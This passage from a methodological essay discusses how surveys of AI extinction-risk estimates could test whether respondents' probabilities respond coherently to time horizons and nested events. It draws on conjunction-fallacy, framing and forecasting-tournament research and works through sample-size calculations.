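Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, measured how much people's answers depend on how visible the nesting is. They tested whether people follow the conjunction rule, which says that two statements are never more likely to both be true than either statement is on its own. This is a form of monotonicity, because the cases where both statements are true are contained in the cases where one is.

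Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem describes Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cared a great deal about social justice as a student. Participants judged how likely she was to be a bank teller, and how likely she was to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

In Tversky and Kahneman's indirect test, separate groups ranked statements about Linda by probability, and each group saw only one of the two critical statements. Undergraduates with no training in statistics gave "feminist bank teller" an average rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. The groups therefore broke the conjunction rule, though the average ranks don't show how many individuals would break it.

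In the "direct-subtle" test, each person ranked one list of eight statements that included both critical ones and five fillers. The average ranks for Linda were again 3.3 and 4.4. Because each person ranked both critical statements, Tversky and Kahneman could now count how often people broke the rule, and 88% of answers across Linda and a similar problem did. Doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability did little better, with 85% breaking the rule on Linda.

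They then tried what they describe as "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make the nesting obvious.

| What participants saw | Participants | Share breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both statements in a list of eight | All levels of training | 88% |
| Only the two statements: which is more probable? | Undergraduates | 85% |
| Only the two statements, each rated from 1 to 9 | Undergraduates | 82% |
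| "Bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | Undergraduates | 57% |
| A choice of which statement to bet on for $10 | Undergraduates | 56% |
| Only the two statements, each rated from 1 to 9 | Graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Asking the same person both questions did little to make the answers consistent. When both statements appeared in a longer list, they received the same average ranks as when separate groups each saw only one of them. Even when shown just the two statements, most undergraduates ranked the nested one as more probable. In interviews afterwards, they had generally noticed the nesting but did not think it settled the matter. One accepted that a nested statement cannot be more probable than the one containing it, but explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." People who express their worry about AI as a percentage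 might say the same.

Tversky and Kahneman conclude that statistical training did not change people's intuitions about Linda, but let them recognise the conjunction rule when they saw the two statements together. AI researchers know probability, so they probably resemble the graduate students. We should therefore expect them to answer side-by-side questions coherently, and such answers are weak evidence about how they answer one question alone.

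Tversky and Kahneman add that a doctor or political analyst usually judges one event at a time, with nothing to prompt a comparison, so separate groups may give a more realistic picture of everyday judgment. The within-subject test is therefore not simply the better one. Seeing the questions side by side may bring a person's answers closer to what she would defend on reflection, but a journalist who asked her for a single estimate would hear something closer to the answers from separate groups.

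Small changes to the questions can reduce this error more than training does. Another group estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. 65% of the group gave a higher figure for the second question. The rate fell to 31% when the researchers first asked what percentage of the men were over 55, to 25% when they asked for a number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage, and to 11% when they did both. An AI survey could do the same by asking in how many of 1,000 equally likely futures each event happens, and by asking about the broader event before the narrower one. It is unknown whether these changes would work as well for questions about extinction, and the cues that Tversky and Kahneman tried on the Linda problem helped much less.

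### Nested numbers and nested stories

A 1983 result bears directly on time horizons. Ninety-six Stanford undergraduates ranked how likely various outcomes were for Peter, a runner whose best mile that season was 4:06. Nobody ranked a mile under 4 minutes as more likely than a mile under 4:06. But 76% ranked "a second half-mile under 1:55 and a mile under 4 minutes" as more likely than one of its two parts.

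Everyone can see that a mile run in under 4:00 is also run in under 4:06. The fast second half is different because it suggests how Peter might reach a time, which makes that time feel more likely. Horizons of 20 and 100 years are like the two times for the mile, so reversals between them should be rare when both appear on one page. A low rate of reversals there would be weak evidence that respondents are coherent in general.

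The loss-of-control version of the AI Impacts question adds a cause to an outcome, which can make the narrower event seem more likely than the broader one. Tversky and Kahneman found this error among professional forecasters. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chance of events in 1983. One group estimated the chance of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the invasion and suspension together. These averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few high answers.

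The AI researchers' higher figure for loss of control follows the same pattern. Nobody in Istanbul had to compare the two events either, so some forecasters might have kept the order if they had seen both.

David Mandel, in *Are Risk Assessments of a Terrorist Attack Coherent?* (2005), found a related effect, in which people gave "a terrorist attack" a higher probability when it was broken down into kinds of attack, although the longer description covered the same events. In an AI survey, a respondent who reads a list of possible catastrophes might raise her estimate because the list is vivid, whatever the time horizon.

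A survey that tests for incoherence should therefore include some pairs in which the narrower event makes the better story, such as "extinction because an AI escaped human control" and "extinction from any AI-related cause". If the pairs differed only in time horizon, nearly everybody would answer coherently.

### Do respondents guess the purpose?

The usual objection to within-subject tests is that participants work out their purpose. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018), in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within‐Subject Designs*, describe a long-standing assumption that participants who do so will override their first answer and make coherent choices, and report that researchers therefore try to mask the design.

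To test whether participants discover the hypothesis, Lambdin and Shaffer gave 72 psychology students both versions of three well-known between-subject experiments, then asked them what the researcher was looking for.

In one experiment, a juror decides which of two divorced parents should get custody of a child, or which should be denied it. In another, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and the options for fighting it are described either by how many would be saved or by how many would die. The third offers pairs of lotteries, and regrouping the same prizes can make the worse lottery look better.

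Even with lenient marking, only 7% of students guessed the hypothesis for the custody case, 32% for the disease and 3% for the lotteries. On a practice example designed to be obvious, 88% had guessed correctly. Professional researchers were poor judges of what students would notice. Of the 46 members of a learned society for decision research who replied, more than half had rated the custody case completely transparent.

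Lambdin and Shaffer conclude that transparency is a poor reason to avoid asking one person both questions. Their results support this for the three experiments they chose, but nested questions about AI are more transparent than any of those. A respondent who reads "within 20 years" and "within 100 years" in otherwise identical sentences can easily see what the researcher varied. The practice example is probably a closer comparison.

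Even when people don't guess the hypothesis, their first answer can influence their second. In another experiment with 89 students, Lambdin and Shaffer randomised which version came first, and reported the choices for all answers and for first answers alone. They don't discuss the second answers, but these can be worked out by subtracting the first answers from the total. The figures for the disease problem are the shares of students who chose the safe option.

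| Wording of the disease problem | Students who saw it first | Students who saw it second |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people saved | 76% | 48% |
| Number of people who die | 27% | 40% |

The wording of the disease problem shifted people's first answers by almost 50 points. When they saw the problem again in different words, it shifted their answers by only about 8, presumably because many recognised the problem or stuck with their first choice. The custody and lottery problems show no such drop. More students guessed the purpose of the disease problem than of the other two, but with only three problems and groups of about 45, this is weak evidence of a link.

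Lambdin and Shaffer read their results as evidence that the two designs lead to the same conclusions. The effects do point in the same direction, but a fall from 50 points to 8 is a big change in size. An AI survey that pooled first and second answers could badly misstate how much the time horizon matters.

### A ready-made scale

Researchers can base a within-subject test on an existing task, Consistency in Risk Perception, which consists almost entirely of nested questions. Respondents estimate the probability of ten everyday events during the next year, then of the same ten during the next five years, marking each answer on a line from 0% to 100%. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007) evaluated it in *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, along with other tasks that measure how well adults make decisions.

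The events include having a car accident, dying from any cause, dying in a terrorist attack, and moving to another state. Researchers can use the twenty answers to make twenty checks.

| Check | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same event over one year and over five | 10 | Having a car accident |
| A narrower and a broader event over the same period | 6 | Dying in a terrorist attack, dying from any cause |
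| Opposites that must add up to 100% | 4 | Moving to another state, staying in the same one |

A respondent's score is the share of the checks she passes. In two of the ten comparisons over time, unlike in the rest, the longer period should not get the higher probability. Driving for five years without an accident requires driving for the first year without one, so the probability of staying accident-free should be no higher for five years than for one. Someone who always gives a larger number for a longer period will fail these two checks. An AI survey could include the same kind of check by asking for the probability that humanity reaches 2050, and 2100, without an AI catastrophe.

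The scale also puts other questions between the two in each pair. Nine questions separate the one-year question about car accidents from the five-year one, and the broad question about theft comes three places before the narrower one about burglary.

The scale gives high scores to flat answers. A respondent who marks 50% for everything passes all twenty checks, because even the answers for opposite events then add up to 100%. One who marks 5% throughout passes sixteen. The scale was meant to measure whether people follow the rules of probability, not whether they respond to the time period. The problem is worse for rare events. Most people's chance of dying in a terrorist attack is so far below 1% that a sensible person would mark the bottom of the line for both periods, and would look the same as someone who ignored the difference. A test for AI risk needs a finer response scale at the low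 end and a count of flat answers as well as reversals.

*Adult – Decision Making Competence*, a University of British Columbia summary of the measure, reports that the combined score on all the tasks correlates at 0.61 with a test of abstract reasoning, 0.50 with reading comprehension, and 0.29 with the Decision Outcome Inventory, which assesses whether people's decisions turn out well. Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (*Robustness of Decision Making Competence*, 2018) found that such scores were fairly stable between the ages of 19 and 30, and that higher scores were associated with less risky behaviour.

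These figures all cover the whole set of tasks, so they don't show how much the risk questions contribute. They also don't show that people who give coherent probabilities give accurate ones. At most, they suggest that coherence is partly a lasting trait, which would make it reasonable to report AI forecasts separately for people who pass the coherence tests.

### Order, spacing and what stays on screen

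Anchoring makes the answers depend on the order of the questions. Suppose a respondent would say 2% for 20 years and 10% for 100 years if asked each question alone, a ratio of five. Suppose also that her second answer always lands halfway between her own view and her first answer. If the 20-year question comes first, she answers 2% and then 6%, so her 100-year estimate is three times her 20-year estimate. If the 100-year question comes first, she answers 10% and then 6%, and the ratio is only about 1.7.

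Randomising the order doesn't remove the anchoring. Respondents like her would answer 4% and 8% on average across the two orders. But it lets the researcher detect the anchoring by comparing the 10% for 100 years from people who saw that question first with the 6% from those who saw it second. If everyone answers in the same order, the researcher can't separate the effect of the horizon from the effect of the question's position.

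Asking about the longest horizon first also causes problems on a coarse scale. A respondent who gives 1% for 100 years, in a box that takes only whole numbers, can give only 1% or 0% for 20 years without contradicting the first answer. Many of the resulting flat answers would be caused by the whole-number limit. Asking about the shortest horizon first leaves plenty of room for higher answers later, but prompts people to raise their estimate at each step because the next date is later.

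Order does not always affect people's answers. Tversky and Kahneman found no effect when they swapped the two statements in the bare Linda problem for half the participants, and no significant effect when they swapped the parts of the heart-attack question. In both cases, though, people saw everything at once and found one answer intuitively appealing. These results are therefore little evidence about order effects in a survey where people enter an estimate for one time horizon before seeing the next.

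Filler questions make the nesting less visible, but they lengthen the survey. The five fillers in the Linda list were enough to hide it from decision-science students. Lambdin and Shaffer suggest treating the designs as a continuum that runs from both conditions on the same page, through separate pages and then separate days, weeks or months, to separate groups. They found no significant difference between same-page and separate-page versions, but with 89 students they could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect.

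A delay of days should weaken anchoring more, since people forget what they typed, but it also gives them time to change their minds. A respondent who says 8% for 20 years one week and 5% for 100 years the next may have read reassuring news in between. People also answer an identical question differently on different days for no particular reason. Repeating one question word for word measures how often answers fall for these reasons. If 10% of respondents give a lower number to the same question a week later, about 10% would "reverse" between 20 and 100 years even if everyone ignored the horizon, and only reversals beyond that share need another explanation.

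If earlier answers stay on screen, respondents can notice that 5% for 100 years is inconsistent with 8% for 20 years and correct it, so the survey tests which estimates they endorse after comparing them. Hiding earlier answers tests what respondents estimate unaided, but some reversals will then be due to forgetting. Either choice is defensible as long as the report says which one the survey used. If the software rejects reversals, the survey can no longer count them.

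#### Checking what people understood

Comprehension checks can test whether respondents took "within 100 years" to mean only the years after the first 20. Tversky and Kahneman used such a check in a study of tennis predictions. In October 1980, 93 people ranked possible results for Björn Borg in the next year's Wimbledon final, and 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. They may have read "lose the first set" as "lose the first set and the match". To test this, the researchers gave a separate group of 56 students sequences of won and lost sets and asked which of the statements each sequence fitted. With very few exceptions, the students marked the sequences correctly, including those where Borg lost the first set and won the match.

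The same check works for AI. Respondents read that AI causes human extinction in 2035 and tick every question whose answer would then be "yes". Someone who leaves "within 100 years" blank has misread that question, so if she gave it a lower probability than a shorter period, that is not evidence of incoherent beliefs. Giving the check to a different group, as Tversky and Kahneman did, avoids revealing the nesting but can't show whether a particular respondent misread a question. Giving it to the same people can, but it should come after they state their probabilities so that it doesn't influence them.

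Tversky and Kahneman also studied internists, and 91% of their answers rated an unlikely symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone. When 62 of the physicians were asked whether they had assumed that the unlikely symptom, when listed alone, was the only one the patient had, 60 said they had not. When the researchers confronted another group of 24 physicians with the same mistake in their own answers, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended it. Tversky and Kahneman use this reaction to define a fallacy. People who have committed one will accept, after an explanation, that they made a real mistake and should have known better, while people who misunderstood the question will say that they knew the answer all along.

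Lambdin and Shaffer recommend another easy check, asking participants at the end what they think the study was about. A researcher could then compare the estimates of people who guessed the purpose with those of people who didn't. If only the guessers gave higher probabilities for the longer horizon, the survey has mostly measured how well people can infer its purpose.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

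The largest set of nested questions about AI risk comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the tournament. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of them specialists in AI. Each forecaster estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe and of extinction caused by AI by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the world's population below 5,000.

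| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Every median rises with the date, and every catastrophe figure is higher than the corresponding extinction figure, so these answers don't look like those of people who give 5% to every question. The AI experts thought catastrophe by 2100 was four times as likely as extinction, so the typical expert did not assume that an AI able to kill hundreds of millions would kill everyone.

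When the deadline moves from about eight years away to about 78, roughly ten times as far, the experts' median estimate for extinction rises 150-fold and the superforecasters' rises 3,800-fold. Both groups evidently thought that almost none of the risk fell before 2030, which made sense in 2022 for anyone who expected dangerous systems to be decades away.

The tournament and the AI Impacts survey differed in their participants, dates, design and time spent, so comparing them can't show that forecasters think about time and AI researchers don't. Tournament forecasters saw the dates vary, and had months to discuss their answers with colleagues and revise them, while each AI researcher saw only one version of the extinction question. Some of the steep rise in the forecasters' estimates may come from being shown three dates and feeling that the numbers ought to increase.

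We also can't tell from the medians how many forecasters were coherent, even though every forecaster answered every question. Comparing the median for 2030 with the median for 2050 ignores which answers came from the same person. Suppose five forecasters gave these probabilities of catastrophe.

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.35% | 10% |
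| 4 | 8% | 5% |
| 5 | 9% | 7% |

The median rises from 0.35% to 5%, as it did for the AI experts, yet four of the five gave an earlier date a higher probability than a later one. Real forecasters are very unlikely to have answered like this, but the medians would look the same if they had. A tournament that asks everyone nested questions should therefore also publish the share of forecasters who reversed in this way and the share who gave two dates the same probability.

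## Combining both tests in one survey

A survey can run both tests on the same people by first asking each respondent one randomly chosen question and then asking the remaining ones. The first answers provide the between-subject test, since later questions cannot affect them. Comparing each respondent's answers to all the questions provides the within-subject test, and the researcher can see how far the two tests disagree.

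### One question first, then the rest

A survey could vary severity and horizon together by asking about three events (AI kills more than a million people, more than 10% of humanity, or everyone) over three horizons (10, 30 and 100 years). This makes a grid of nine cells, each with one question, such as "What is the probability that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within 30 years?"

The software picks one cell at random for each respondent and shows that question alone. Once she answers, she can't go back to it. The other eight questions follow in random order, one to a page, and any extra questions come at the end.

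The first answers alone form a between-subject test, because respondents gave them before seeing any other question. All nine answers together form the within-subject test. The difference between the two results measures the effect of seeing the questions together. Suppose the typical first answer is 4% for 10 years and 5% for 100 years, a ratio of 1.25, but across all nine answers the typical respondent gives an estimate for 100 years that is 2.5 times their estimate for 10 years. Seeing the questions together has then doubled the measured ratio.

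The first answers provide a valid between-subject test only if nothing before them reveals the survey's design. A consent form titled "How does AI risk depend on the time frame?" would reveal it, as would a warm-up question about extinction. Instructions can explain how to enter a small probability, but their examples should use only one date.

AI Impacts could have run this protocol with little extra work, since it already assigned its three extinction questions at random. If each researcher had then answered the other two, the headline medians would have been the same. The survey would also have shown how many individuals rate extinction through loss of control as more likely than extinction from AI in general, whereas answers from separate groups could only put bounds on that number.

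### A precedent from framing research

Psychologists have used the same design to study framing, the effect of describing one choice in two ways. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave 292 Princeton undergraduates both wordings of the disease problem that Lambdin and Shaffer also used. About 50 minutes of unrelated tasks separated the versions. The researchers randomised the order and renamed the options to make the repetition harder to spot.

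In their first answers, 25% of students chose the risky option when they read about lives saved and 57% when they read about lives lost, a difference of 32 points. When students answered both versions, 72% made the same choice twice, about 21% chose the safe option for lives saved and the risky option for lives lost, and about 7% did the reverse. The net effect within people was therefore about 14 points, less than half the effect among first answers. On a second problem, a vote between two candidates, the effect was 16 points among first answers and about 5 within people.

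Fifty minutes and new names did not keep people's first answers from influencing their second.

In an AI survey, the effect of time horizon may well be larger within subjects than between subjects, the reverse of the pattern for framing effects. Consistent respondents give the same answer to two descriptions of one choice, so seeing both descriptions pulls their answers together. Their estimates for two time horizons will usually differ, so seeing both horizons should push the estimates apart unless respondents anchor on their first number.

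### Waiting before the second wave

To weaken anchoring, a delayed version of the protocol puts a week or more between the first answer and the other eight. LeBoeuf and Shafir found that students who enjoy hard thinking were more consistent than other students when they saw the versions of a question less than an hour apart. They cite an experiment by Levin and colleagues in which this advantage disappeared when the versions were a week apart. They reason that after a long enough gap, even thoughtful people may not notice that a consistency rule applies.

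Researchers lose respondents when they put a delay between the two waves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on the same survey given before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Of the 129 people who completed the first survey, only 89 could be matched to a second one about an hour later, a loss of 31%. At that rate, a researcher who needs 35 complete pairs must start with about 51 people, and a week's gap could easily lose more. The losses don't affect the between-subject test, which uses only the first wave, but they can distort the within-subject test if, for example, the least worried people don't come back. The researcher can check for this by comparing the first answers of people who returned with those of people who didn't.

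Randomizing which time horizon people answer for first corrects for a general shift in opinion between the waves. Suppose everyone's true 100-year estimate is twice their 10-year estimate, and bad news between the waves raises every estimate by half. People who answered for 10 years first will show a ratio of 3, and people who answered for 100 years first will show a ratio of 1.33. The geometric mean of the two is 2, the true ratio.

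### What to calculate

Here is an invented respondent's full set of answers.

| | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a million deaths | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| More than 10% of humanity | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Everyone | 1% | 2% | 1% |

The grid contains 27 nested pairs, but the researcher needs to check only the 12 pairs of neighbouring cells, because if probabilities never fall between neighbours as the event widens, they never fall in any nested pair. This respondent's probabilities rise in eight of the 12 pairs, stay the same in three and fall in one (from 2% for extinction within 30 years to 1% within 100).

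Her *share of reversals* is 1 in 12. For the whole sample, the researcher should report both the share of pairs that reverse and the share of people with at least one reversal, since a few careless people could produce most of the reversals. The second share grows with the length of the survey. If everyone reversed 2% of pairs at random, about 22% of people would reverse at least one of the twelve.

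The *share of exactly flat pairs*, counted separately from the reversals, is 3 in 12.

The *size of a reversal* is the higher probability divided by the lower one, which is 2 in her case. Someone who answers 50% and then 48% has a larger reversal in percentage points but has barely changed their estimate, while she has halved hers.

The *slope*, or horizon elasticity, measures how strongly a person's answers respond to the horizon overall. The researcher plots the logarithm of each answer against the logarithm of the horizon and fits a line. Logarithms compare answers by ratio, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 20%. A slope of 1 means that a horizon ten times as long gets a probability ten times as high, and a slope of 0 means no overall response. The respondent's three rows have slopes of about 0.3 for a million deaths, 0.7 for 10% of humanity and 0 for extinction.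 The slope for extinction hides a reversal, because those answers rise and then fall back. The rungs for severity have no natural spacing, so the researcher can use the average ratio between answers at neighbouring rungs instead.

#### Why each person's ratio comes first

Dividing the median 100-year answer by the median 10-year answer can give the wrong result for the typical response to the horizon, even when everyone has answered both questions.

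| Respondent | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Median | 5% | 10% | 1 |

The medians double, although two of the three people didn't change their estimates. A ratio of medians can also understate the change. If the three had moved from 1% to 4%, from 5% to 5% and from 10% to 20%, both medians would be 5%, although the typical person doubled her estimate. Calculating each person's ratio and then taking the median avoids both errors. The 150-fold rise among AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament is a ratio of medians, so the typical expert's own estimate may have risen by much more or much less.

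The median ratio also limits the influence of anyone who moves from 0.001% to 1%, a factor of 1,000. But it can't be calculated from separate groups, because they provide no individual ratios. To measure the gap between the two tests, the researcher should average logarithms in both. The average of people's log ratios equals the difference between the average logs, so the two tests then estimate the same quantity.

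### How many people the survey needs

AI risk estimates vary widely between people. In the December 2024 AI Impacts round, the middle half of answers ranged from 1% to 25%. On a base-10 log scale, a normal distribution with that spread has a standard deviation of about 1, so people typically differ from the average by a factor of about ten.

Say the researcher wants to detect a doubling, which is a difference of log10(2) = 0.301. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. For separate groups:

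People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

SD is the standard deviation of the log answers and d is the log difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With SD = 1 and d = 0.301, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 / 0.0906, or about 173 respondents per group.

When the same people answer both questions, only the variation in their differences matters:

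People in all = 2 × (1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

Here r is the correlation between a person's two log answers. If people who are unusually worried about one horizon are about as worried about the other, r is high and most of the variation cancels. With r = 0.8, the formula gives about 35.

| Design | Correlation between answers | People in all |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | does not apply | 346 |
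| Same people, both questions | 0.5 | 87 |
| Same people, both questions | 0.8 | 35 |
| Same people, both questions | 0.9 | 18 |

For small samples, these figures are too low by two or three people. A delay between waves will probably lower the correlation, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.5 more than doubles the number of people required.

The combined survey needs enough people to compare first answers between groups. Comparing any two single cells takes 173 people in each, or about 1,557 across the nine. If the researcher instead pools the three severities and compares everyone whose first question was about 10 years with everyone whose first question was about 100, adjusting for severity, she needs 173 people per horizon, or about 519 in all. The same people can be used to test the response to severity. With this smaller sample, she can estimate the average response to the horizon but can't say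 much about whether it is weaker for extinction than for a million deaths.

A sample of 35 would be too small for the other measures. If three of the 35 respondents reversed, the 95% confidence interval for the share of reversals would run from about 2% to 23%. With 519 respondents and a share near 10%, the margin of error would be under three percentage points.

The required sample size depends even more on the size of the effect than on the spread of the answers. If respondents treated the risk as constant over time, a horizon ten times as long would give an estimate nearly ten times as high, and 16 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a rise from 4% to 5% takes nearly 1,700 per group. Respondents who think most of the danger will come early can be expected to give only slightly higher estimates for a longer horizon.

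To report flat answers as a finding, the researcher needs an equivalence test. If there is truly no effect, ruling out a doubling takes about 189 people per group, slightly more than the 173 needed to detect a doubling.

### Zeros and round numbers

The formulas assume that answers are spread smoothly on a log scale, but real answers include zeros, which have no logarithm. Dropping the zeros removes the least worried people. Replacing them with a small number can make the analysis depend heavily on the number chosen. Suppose 90% of people give answers centred on 5%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 on the log scale, and 10% answer zero. Replacing the zeros with 0.1% gives a required sample of about 100 people per group, while replacing them with 0.0001% gives about 400.

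Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) discuss a similar problem in scoring forecasters in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives a score of minus infinity and can never recover. They also warn that tiny probabilities are unstable, because people tend to overweight them when a question draws attention to them and ignore them otherwise. A change from 0.01% to 0.1% may therefore reflect very little thought.

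A box that accepts "1 in ___" should reduce the number of zeros. For those that remain, the researcher can ask whether the respondent means impossible or less than one in a million, or use measures that don't need logarithms. Answers of 0% and 0% are a flat pair, and 0% followed by 1% is a rise, whatever the zero stands for. The median of individual ratios can still be calculated too, since a rise from zero counts as a ratio above the middle.

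Rounding mainly affects the count of flat pairs. Suppose everyone's true estimate doubles between two horizons, and the estimates for the shorter horizon are spread evenly on a log scale between 1% and 10%. If people write down whichever of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% is closest in ratio, about a quarter of the sample will give flat answers even though every true estimate doubled. For example, someone who moves from 3% to 6% writes 5% both times. Rounding can also exaggerate a change, since someone who moves from 1.5% to 3% writes 1% and then 5%, a fivefold rise.

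Offering ranges instead of a blank box makes the problem worse. At the Harvard event, 61% of people chose the same range before and after an hour devoted to the case that AI could cause extinction. Moving up one range meant a change of anywhere from 5 to 20 points, so some of those people probably changed their estimates without changing range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that its seven ranges limit the changes it could detect.

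### Reading the two results together

In this table, "flat" means that the researcher has ruled out a difference as large as the one she set out to detect.

| Pattern | First answers, across groups | All answers, within people | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat first, sensitive later | About equal for 10 and 100 years | Most people give 100 years more | Published answers to single questions ignore the horizon, but people use it when they see it vary | Whether the later answers are real beliefs or a response to the hint |
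| Flat both times | About equal | Most people give the same number | Neither the wording nor the comparison changes the estimate | Whether people expect the danger early, round their answers or report a feeling |
| Sensitive both times | Higher for 100 years | Most people give 100 years more | The figures depend on the horizon even without a hint | Whether the response is the right size, and whether the figures are accurate |
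| Reversed | Higher for the contained event | Many people give the contained event more | Some people's stated probabilities are incoherent | Whether they misread the question or would correct the answer |

Answers can also be sensitive at first and less sensitive later, which suggests that people are anchoring on their first number. The two tests can disagree about reversals too. If the contained event scores higher among first answers but few people rate it higher once they have seen both questions, the two wordings probably prompted different lines of thought, and people corrected for this when they could compare the questions.

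Flat both times is the hardest pattern to interpret, and a few further questions can help to explain it.

### Telling worry from belief

#### A separate rating of worry

At the end of the survey, respondents can rate how worried they are about AI from 0 to 10. The analysis can then test whether the horizon still affects first answers among people who are equally worried. If a group asked about 10 years and a group asked about 100 years both average 7 for worry and both say 5%, their probabilities contain little information beyond the worry rating. A high correlation between worry and probability would prove little, because anyone who sincerely thinks extinction is likely should be worried.

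The scale needs enough range that most participants don't choose the highest answer. Before the Harvard event, 73% of the matched participants already strongly agreed, the highest answer available, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so their ratings couldn't distinguish the worried from the very worried.

#### A hazard with a known rate

A control question about asteroids can show whether a respondent is able to use a time horizon at all. On a common estimate, an asteroid at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, so the chance of an impact is about 1 in 50,000 over 10 years and 1 in 5,000 over 100. Respondents don't need to know the rate, because even someone who thinks such impacts are a hundred times more common should give a figure about ten times higher for 100 years than for 10. The main defence of giving the same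 AI risk estimate for both horizons is that the danger is concentrated in the next decade, and nobody has a good reason to believe that about asteroids.

Suppose a respondent given a longer time horizon raises her asteroid estimate tenfold but leaves her AI estimate at 5%. She evidently understands time horizons, so her unchanged answer has to do with AI. She may expect the danger early, or her feelings about AI may have kept her from doing the arithmetic. If neither estimate changes, she probably ignores time horizons in general, and an expectation of early danger is a less likely explanation for her AI answer.

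Asteroid probabilities are so small that many people will enter zero for every horizon. A made-up hazard with a higher probability avoids this. A dam with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 9.6% chance of failing within 10 years, 26% within 30 and 63% within 100. Because the question states the yearly rate, it tests only whether people can accumulate risk over time. A survey could include both hazards and ask about them after the AI questions for most respondents. A random subset could get the asteroid question first, which would also give a between-subject test for the control.

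#### Asking people to explain a flat pair

After a respondent finishes, the software can show her two of her answers, say 5% within 10 years and 5% within 30, and ask why they are the same. She might say that the danger will come early or not at all, that the difference was too small to report, or that she hadn't thought about the time horizons.

People can easily invent a reason for their answers afterwards, so asking for another number is more informative than asking for an explanation. The researcher asks: "Suppose 10 years pass without such a catastrophe. What is the chance of one in the following 20 years?" Someone who expects the danger early should answer close to zero. An answer of 3% would contradict her equal estimates for 10 and 30 years, which left no risk for the last 20.

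Karger and colleagues illustrate insensitivity to time with a forecaster who thinks war within the next three years is less likely than war in each of those years. A forecaster who gives the same probability for both horizons passes that check, so the follow-up question catches people the check misses. Karger and colleagues consider such checks especially valuable for extreme events with probabilities near zero, where accuracy is hard to measure and even careful judges can be erratic.

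Asking for reasons earlier, with the first answer, probably wouldn't make that answer more considered. In another experiment with 365 students and seven problems, LeBoeuf and Shafir required half the students to justify every choice. The wording of the problems affected these students about as much as the others. Asking for reasons this early would also change the first answers that the between-subject test depends on.

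### Clever respondents and single questions

Research on cognitive ability suggests that people who reason well do better mostly when they see the questions together, so experts' reasoning skill may help them less on the between-subject test.

*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many well-known biases, including framing and the conjunction effect (the error in the "Linda the bank teller" problem), were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) specifies that this independence holds when separate groups see the different versions. For tasks that test probabilistic and scientific reasoning more directly, it reports correlations with intelligence of roughly 0.20 to 0.35. Squared, these correlations mean that intelligence is associated with about 4%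 to 12% of the variation in performance.

The framing experiment shows the same split within one sample, though with a different trait. LeBoeuf and Shafir measured how much students enjoy effortful thinking. On the disease problem, 79% of students above the median chose consistently across the two versions, compared with 65% of those below it. On the vote between candidates, the figures were 68% and 56%. But the wording swayed both groups' first answers equally. The students above the median were more consistent because they were better at noticing that they had met the problem before.

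If estimates of AI risk work the same way, researchers who know probability well could give coherent answers across all nine cells even if their first answers ignored the horizon as much as anyone else's. But these studies tested university students, and they measured choices between options rather than estimates of probability. Superforecasters who each saw only one deadline for Assad's fall still gave estimates that differed sensibly between the two deadlines, which suggests that some people do take the horizon into account unprompted.

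The combined protocol can test this directly if it ends with a short numeracy test. The researcher splits the sample at the median score and compares the two halves on both measures. A difference in coherence should be easy to detect, but detecting a difference in the first answers requires a large sample. The survey needs about 346 people in each of four groups, or nearly 1,400 in all, to detect that the more numerate half doubles its estimate between two horizons while the other half's estimate stays the same. With a smaller sample, finding no link between numeracy and first answers would be weak evidence that none exists.

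## Asking for probabilities across a range of dates

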